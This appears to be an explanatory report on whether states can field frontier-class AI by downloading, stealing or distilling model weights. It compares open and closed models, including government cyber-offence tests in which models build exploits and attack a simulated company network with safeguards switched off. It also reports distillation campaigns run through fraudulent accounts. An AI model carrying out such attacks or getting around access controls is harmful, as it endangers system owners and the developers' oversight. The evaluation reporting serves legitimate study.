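# Open-weight and stolen AI models as a substitute for training one's own

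## Latent capability, fielded capability and the place of model weights

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the files containing the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over a network, and their models are called closed-weight. Other developers, at present mainly Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A state that could never have trained a leading model can therefore obtain a copy of one by download or theft. During 2026, governments faced the practical question of how useful such a copy is compared with the ability to train models at home.

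On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) reports that developers may download, deploy and fine-tune the model (adapt it to a purpose through further, much cheaper training). *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, relays the company's statement that use is free, both for internal research and in finished products, and gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (another name for weights). Suppose a ministry in a small country wants the model. It has a data centre for tax and population records but no cluster that could train a large model. At one byte per parameter the files come to 2.8 terabytes, so over a one-gigabit line the ministry could download a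 model close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at the time, in a little over six hours.

The ministry has a reason to want its own copy of a model instead of a subscription, because a foreign licensing order cannot cut off access to weights already stored on its own disks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, describes how on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July.

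By the next morning, the ministry has model weights that were very expensive to produce, but it cannot yet use them. International relations scholars have long had terms for this gap between having a resource and being able to use it.

### Latent power and fielded power

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Wealth and Power* (2001), a chapter of his book on great-power rivalry, divides power into two kinds. Latent power consists of the socio-economic resources, chiefly wealth and population, that a state could use to build armed forces. Military power consists of the forces it already has, primarily its army and then the air and naval forces that support it. He wants to measure the two separately because wealth is a poor guide to military power. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain held close to 70 per cent of the wealth of the European great powers but never built a force that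 seriously threatened France, Germany or Russia. By 1942 Germany had overrun much of the Soviet Union's industrial west and appears to have had more than three times the Soviet Union's economic weight, yet Soviet factories built 24,446 tanks that year and German factories built 9,200. Mearsheimer argues that states convert different shares of their wealth into forces, do so with different efficiency, and buy different kinds of forces.

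A smaller episode in the same chapter is closer to the ministry's position, and shows that a state can get one element of power from abroad and still lack the others. Before 1914 Russia could not afford the railways it needed to bring its army to the German border, so its ally France subsidised them. The money helped with that shortage, but Russian industry still could not arm the troops, and in 1915 some soldiers had to wait for casualties to free up a rifle.

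The distinction is clearer for nuclear weapons, because many states could build a bomb but have not. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, of which only ten acquired an arsenal. Fuhrmann later raised the count to 33 in a talk at UCLA. Japan is the usual example of a country with the capacity but no arsenal. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, judge that it could probably develop a weapon within months, and find little public evidence that it has active plans to.

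Levite and Dalton also estimate how long a state at each stage would need to build a nuclear weapon. A state with latency, meaning a general technical capacity with no weapons purpose, is more than two years away. A state that is hedging, or deliberately keeping the option open, is more than six months away, and a threshold state could have a first device within three to six months of deciding to build one. They stress that these estimates are rough and that the components mature separately, so a state may have nearly enough fissile material and still lack a way to deliver a warhead. One can likewise ask how many months a state is from a working AI system and which component is delaying it.

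Nuclear latency has some value of its own. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that states able to build a bomb are less often the target of militarised disputes. AI differs from nuclear weapons, though, because a state gets most of the benefit of a nuclear arsenal from having it, whereas an AI system is useful only while it runs, and running it costs money every hour. Fielded AI capability therefore means the AI systems a state has running and in use, at the scale it needs. Latent AI capability means the inputs (chips, energy, researchers, data, money) from which a state could produce AI capability, whatever its intentions.

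The model weights the ministry downloaded are an intermediate product, so they fit neither definition. They are not an input like chips or researchers, because developing the next model from them requires many other resources, and officials cannot use them until they run on hardware. Their value depends on their place in the chain of production.

### From chips to a working system

The chain begins with accelerators, chips such as data-centre GPUs that perform the same arithmetic on very large tables of numbers at once. Training and running a model both consist almost entirely of that arithmetic. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the world's AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The next input is data, which includes text, code,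 images and, increasingly, material that developers generate for training. Researchers decide what to try with the chips and data, and most of what they try never reaches a released model.

Training turns these inputs into weights, which start out as random numbers. The training software runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction for each next token (a short word or part of one) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of accelerators repeat this step over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. Further rounds train the model to follow instructions and carry out longer tasks.

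Training a model produces a set of files, the weights. Someone who copies them gets the result of the work but not the chips, the training data or the team's knowledge of which experiments failed, and gains little of the skill that produced the model.

The next link is inference, in which operators load the weights into accelerator memory and compute an answer one token at a time. Each answer uses more compute (computing power). The last link is integration into an organisation. In the ministry's case, somebody has to connect the model to the records it should draw on, decide what it may see and do, check its output, and teach officials when to rely on it.

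### What training costs, and who owns the compute

Costs are spread very unevenly along this chain. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI split the cost of developing a frontier model into hardware (47–67 per cent), research staff (29–49 per cent) and energy (2–6 per cent), and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the institute's estimates up to July 2026, by which time the most expensive run was estimated to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are very uncertain, and they spread the price of the hardware over its working life, whereas a state starting from nothing has to buy it outright. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. If the cost scales with size, a data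 centre a tenth as large would still cost nearly $4 billion.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A follower can skip many of the failed experiments because the leaders' results show which ideas work, and Epoch AI concludes in the same analysis that it could replicate those results for a fraction of the original cost.

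A poorer state could perhaps wait and then train its own model instead of using a copy, but a copy is available at once, and for a small state the wait is longer than Woodward and Rogoyski suggest. They write that a determined state can always build last year's model, since algorithmic progress alone halves the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the bill falls by a little less than two thirds in a year, so a run that costs $300 million today would still cost over $100 million next year, before any experiments or salaries. Their own example, a model that cost tens of millions in 2023 and single-digit millions in 2026, spans three years.

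Copying the weights, by contrast, takes the ministry an afternoon. A large developer's accounts give some idea of the spending a copier avoids. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of that compute, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The company does not publish the split between those purposes, and a state would have to pay for its own internal use too, so the avoidable share is somewhat under two thirds, though still the larger part.

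A developer pays to train each model only once, but then starts on the next. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

A few owners hold most of the compute that such spending buys. The United Nations University (UNU) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Ownership is even more concentrated by country. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing an index by the Center for a New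 American Security, write that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries.

These shares measure latent capability only loosely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, not who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The Chinese total also omits smuggled chips. Meta and Google use much of their own stock to rank posts and place advertisements, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Mearsheimer had the same problem with national income, so he counted "mobilizable wealth", the part that a government can spend on military forces. The chips in Google's data centres are American latent capability to the extent that Washington could direct their use, which nobody has measured well.

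### The shortcut claim

A state that cannot train a frontier model can still field frontier-class AI if it obtains the weights of one, because it can then start from the stage after training. It has to supply inference and integration, but not the large cluster, data, algorithms and experienced team that training requires. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for serving open-weight or licensed models to government and critical industries would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for an attempt at the frontier. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if they were considerably off.

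The claim is only about fielded capability. The day after the download, the ministry's country has no more accelerators or researchers than before, and it could not train a successor to the model.

A state can obtain the capability in three ways. It can download published weights, such as those of Kimi K3, but then the publisher decides what is available and when. It can steal the weights of a closed-weight model, much as the Soviet Union and Libya obtained foreign nuclear weapon designs, with very different results. Or it can use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires no access to the original weights, but it requires a model to train, accelerators to train it on and people who know how. A state that distils still has to do the last part of the training link itself, so distillation supports the claim only in a weakened form.

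Four conditions have to hold together, and any of them can fail while the others are met.

The weights have to be good enough for a ministry's tasks. Since January 2026, open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on the composite index in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though a general index is only a rough guide to performance on those tasks.

The state needs enough compute to run the model for everyone who will use it. Moonshot had the weights for Kimi K3 and the team that made them, but three days after unveiling the model it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

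A state must also be able to use the systems it runs. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that none of the cheaper forms of AI sovereignty works without people who can evaluate, adapt and operate the systems, and they allow tens of millions of dollars a year for testing and talent. Finding the money is probably easier than finding the people, since a ministry that has never run such a system has few staff who could judge whether it is working.

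The remaining condition is a supply of newer weights, because those of July 2026 will fall behind as the frontier moves. The state does not control that supply. Beijing could restrict what Chinese firms publish, a risk that Woodward and Rogoyski think is underrated by those who rely on open weights as insurance. They advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, under their own control. That protects the ministry against losing Kimi K3 but does not give it the model that replaces Kimi K3.

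## How close published weights come to the frontier

A state that relies on copied weights will mostly be copying Chinese ones. In July 2026 Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* listed the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. All five were open-weight models from Chinese companies (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai). Low prices explain part of that popularity, but Chinese models also score highest among open-weight models. From November 2025 onwards, government testers in Washington and London found that the strongest open-weight models came from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

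American companies publish weights too, but so far not those of their best models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and its closed flagship GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests. That gap is wider than the one it now measures between the best open and closed models. Nvidia is expanding a family of open models, and Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, released its first open model in July 2026. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with a second committee, still found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. The committee wants the federal government to help build one, which gives it a reason to stress the shortage, but the OpenRouter ranking also supports its finding.

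Chinese developers also hold some models back. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but sells access to Qwen3-Max only over the network. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, presents the open-weight releases as help for less developed nations. The House Homeland Security Committee instead describes a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and thinks Chinese firms have already begun to charge for that dependence.

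### Counting the months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's capability lag as the time from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test to the open model's release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of difficult tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level in early March, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

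The 3.4 months measure only how much earlier closed models had reached GLM-5.2's June level. In the same week, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, stood at 60. The lag doesn't measure how far closed models had advanced since they were at GLM-5.2's level, or how long an open model would need to reach 60.

The lag also grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. If no open model had surpassed GLM-5.2 by the end of September, the lag would have been nearly seven months. A figure taken on release day therefore shows the lag at its smallest.

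Epoch AI gets round this by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This calculation produces the four-month average quoted earlier, but the result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly". Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on resampled test scores and treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, so a model that is probably a little worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

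In the same analysis, the best open model was 8 points behind on an average day (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so four months looks like the low end of what the data support.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead describes two years of narrowing, to a gap of four to eight months. The report covers models up to October 2025 and relies on outside data for this comparison. A change of a month in either direction is smaller than the difference made by Epoch AI's choice of rule.

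The gap is surprisingly small given the difference in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, more than eighty times as many, to train Grok 4, released six months earlier, though it labels that figure speculative. The two models score almost the same, 148.2 for Kimi K2.5 and 147.4 for Grok 4. Better methods account for some of the difference in computing power, and distillation may account for some of the rest.

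### Two months behind, or eight

The measured gap can depend heavily on the choice of tests. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, downloaded the weights and ran them on rented cloud hardware. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its nine tests before seeing any results. They covered five fields, and two of the tests used problems that are not public.

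To combine the tests, CAISI borrows a method from exam marking called Item Response Theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times better odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about fourteen times better odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

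The formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that GPT-5.5 is ahead by the same factor on every kind of task. Its lead in the individual scores is far less even. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic restricted access because it feared misuse. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
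|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
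| ExploitBench | Building an attack on a known flaw | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The lag is close to zero on the first two rows because nearly every strong model gets almost everything right, so the tests can no longer separate them. On the last three rows, GLM-5.2 scores between a third and three fifths as high as the closed models. Averaging across the fields, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had claimed a level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

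CAISI had found the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. That model beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests (93.1 against 91.8 per cent) and came within a few points of it on graduate science. On Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking exercises, it scored 40.0 per cent, against 73.5 for GPT-5 and 49.5 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It also trailed Opus 4, then almost six months old, on software engineering.

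One explanation is that developers may train, deliberately or not, on problems that resemble public tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers optimise harder for the public ones. GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench fits this explanation, since CAISI wrote the test and has never published it. But GLM-5.2 also does badly on CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, which are public. All three tests set long tasks in which the model must try something, look at the result and correct itself, whereas the mathematics and science tests require only one answer. Task length probably explains at least as much of the gap as test secrecy does.

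Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Testers limit how many tokens a model may use, and a tight limit penalises a model that needs many tokens to finish a task. In its test of V4 Pro, CAISI allowed one million tokens, weighted by type, for a PortBench task, while AISI allows up to 100 million for a simulated network attack.

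Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public results exist for it, and leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves. The measured lag leaves out the months when such a model exists but outsiders cannot test it. Of the sources of error here, this one is the hardest to correct from outside, and it always makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### The British measurements on hacking

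Government testers have studied cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, most closely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

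AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These results held at all four difficulty levels, although someone with at most three years' experience could typically solve 43 of the 70 tasks, and only 8 are at expert level. The open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI reran the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, so the token limit was not distorting the result, at least on these tasks.

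The second, longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new.

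The lag was four or five months on short tasks and about seven months or more on the long task. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on only a few simulated networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. It thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open models, since nobody tuned the tests to get the best performance from them.

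AISI also warned that the open models in its study matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. It declined to predict whether later open models would make similar jumps.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios wrote that it rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. A week later, before Moonshot had published the weights, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities.

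The first of its two tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. A model receives a version of V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, all discovered after 2023, and the model earns credit on each for the levels of attack it reaches. Lower levels include crashing the program, and higher ones include reading and writing memory it should not touch. The highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

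Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a hacking test, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 reached the top level on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mainly from the answers of American models, which refuse hacking requests. That would explain why its general scores are strong and its hacking scores weak, though nobody has shown it.

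The second test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

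UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability over time, but they based its position on ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a few tests. Other models' positions are based on many more tasks. Small differences on ExploitBench mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 when CAISI tested it and 24 in the joint assessment two weeks later. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, did not penalise models for setting off alarms, and was designed to include a working attack path. A real network would probably stop both Kimi K3 and the American models more often.

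The most important caveat for a state choosing between a copy and a subscription is that the testers switched off the closed models' usual safeguards, to measure the most the models could do. Paying customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block any of its attempted attacks. A government without special access to the American models would therefore be comparing Kimi K3's 32 per cent with a product that refuses much of the work, so the gap in usable ability is smaller than the measured gap.

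### Evaluations since August

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after delaying it two weeks for extra safety tests. Testers have since measured its hacking ability in different ways and got conflicting results, several of which appear in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it has recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the two sets of attacks were not identical. Anthropic, however, found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. Anthropic has no obvious reason to overrate a Chinese rival, although it gains if governments take the danger of open weights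 seriously.

Estimates of the lag in months differ too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which CAISI belongs, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months on a separate index of cyber tests. The two estimates may reflect the same finding, counted from different dates. Four months before the model's release in August is April, and six to seven months before Epoch AI's article in mid-October is March or April. If Epoch AI counted back from publication, the two bodies agree about which closed models GLM-5.3 resembles.

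Epoch AI also reported a test similar to ExploitBench. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working attacks during that interval, each needing only one click from the victim. The result can't be converted into an ExploitBench score, because the browser was different and Epoch AI ran its experiment differently from the British and American testers. But a few months earlier, Kimi K3 had not produced one complete exploit in 41 tries.

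The result most favourable to open models comes from A Security, an Israeli company that sells automated security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company generated new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so that no model could have seen them in training. It ran seven models in its own four-agent system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86 per cent and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The best of the five closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also averaged 86 per cent.

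The test had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 per cent is a single flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. Each model started from the same 100 leads and worked inside software that organised the search, which removed much of the long planning that had stalled open models in The Last Ones. The test is good evidence that an open model can do well-defined security work as one part of a larger system, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

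The newest measurement outside hacking is of visual reasoning. Epoch AI showed models 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and asked questions about the assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. Developers are unlikely to have trained for such an odd test.

### Reading the gap

These results could mean that open models are a few months behind at everything, or that they are close on routine work and much further behind on the hardest work. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models trailing American ones, while public debate keeps describing China as about to catch up. The measurements leave little doubt that Chinese models trail, but they are less clear on whether the lag is the same size for all kinds of work.

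Open-weight models trail the frontier by moderately more months on hard tasks than on easy ones. AISI measured a lag of four or five months on short cyber tasks and about seven on its simulated network. On CAISI's broad suite, DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind and GLM-5.2 was six, with the largest shortfalls on long tasks and unpublished problems. No measurement suggests that open models are years behind at anything these bodies test.

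A lag of a few months can be a large gap in ability when the frontier advances quickly. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, below the 40.7 per cent that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5, which was released twelve weeks earlier. The lag on that test was therefore at least twelve weeks, which is consistent with the four to seven months in the AISI study. On the hardest level, the same few months separated a model that never succeeded from models that succeeded about half the time, because the leading models had improved rapidly in the spring. A state that needs a particular capability should therefore check whether the copy has it.

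How much a shortfall matters also depends on the job. An attacker can run Kimi K3 ten times against a poorly defended network and needs only one success, as long as the failures go unnoticed. A ministry that wants a model to process thousands of benefit claims unsupervised cannot use one that finishes correctly one time in ten. Most of a ministry's first tasks would be easier than that. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are already fast and capable enough for many routine tasks, and in CAISI's 2025 tests Kimi K2 Thinking was within a point of Opus 4 on a multilingual knowledge test. But none of the evaluators has tested the work itself, which for a ministry means reading tax and population records in the country's language and applying its rules.

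## Training a model on another model's answers

American officials say distillation is largely why the gap between Chinese and American models is small despite the difference in computing power. Chinese officials reply that every developer distils, including American ones. The dispute matters to other countries because the weights they download may owe some of their quality to closed American models, whose owners are trying to stop distillation.

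### How distillation works

A developer starts with questions in a field where its own model is weak. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. It discards the wrong or badly written answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, as it did with ordinary text, but the examples are far fewer and much better suited to the purpose.

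A model can be trained on a fairly small number of another model's answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents for a report that NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because it saves money, since a team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese military also work on the method, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*.

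Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. For each next token, a teacher gives every token x in its vocabulary a probability p(x), and the student gives it a probability q(x). In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, training lowers

−Σ p(x) log q(x),

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer of a closed model sees only the token t that the teacher chose, and can therefore lower only −log q(t). Suppose the teacher gave "rose" a probability of 60 per cent and "increased" 35 per cent. The customer's copy contains "rose", and nothing in it shows that "increased" was nearly as good, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original method is impossible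 with closed models for this reason. Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute the whole list of probabilities.

A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 gets everything the model can do, including abilities nobody has tested. Distilling a model captures only the behaviour that the distiller's questions drew out, and it requires a student model capable of learning that behaviour. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that distilling a model with eight billion parameters takes about 622 GPU-hours, compared with 1.2 million to train one from scratch. The estimate makes sense only if the teacher and a pretrained student already exist, because 622 GPU-hours is not enough to pretrain a model of that size.

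A copier that uses distillation must also still carry out the most expensive later stage, reinforcement learning, itself. In this stage, the student model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lambert writes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in this stage, and that another model's answers cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, likewise treats distilled answers mainly as a way to get started and credits reinforcement learning with the large gains.

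### The accusations of 2026

Chinese developers have been suspected of training on other models' answers since at least January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) later gave detailed figures. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions focused on coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

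Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses and on data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the matching without Anthropic's logs, though Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises similar disclosures that OpenAI and Google made that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, and Google reported a rise in such attempts against Gemini.

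To estimate how much training data the exchanges provided, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The comparable data set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so he thinks this amount could meaningfully improve a model. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but his assumption gives it 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. The upper figure is close to the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI estimates is needed to distil R1 into a smaller model. A better reason for Lambert's view is that DeepSeek already had its own reasoning model.

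Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused mainly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American models, in a memo of 23 April. In July he accused Moonshot of having distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July. Moonshot had more time than that, because 1 July is only when access resumed after the June licensing order. The time was still short, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, also concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

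On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accuse the six of collecting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, not merely a supplement. They listed 18 American models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot had allegedly used for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Moonshot may well have queried Fable 5 too late for its answers to matter much.

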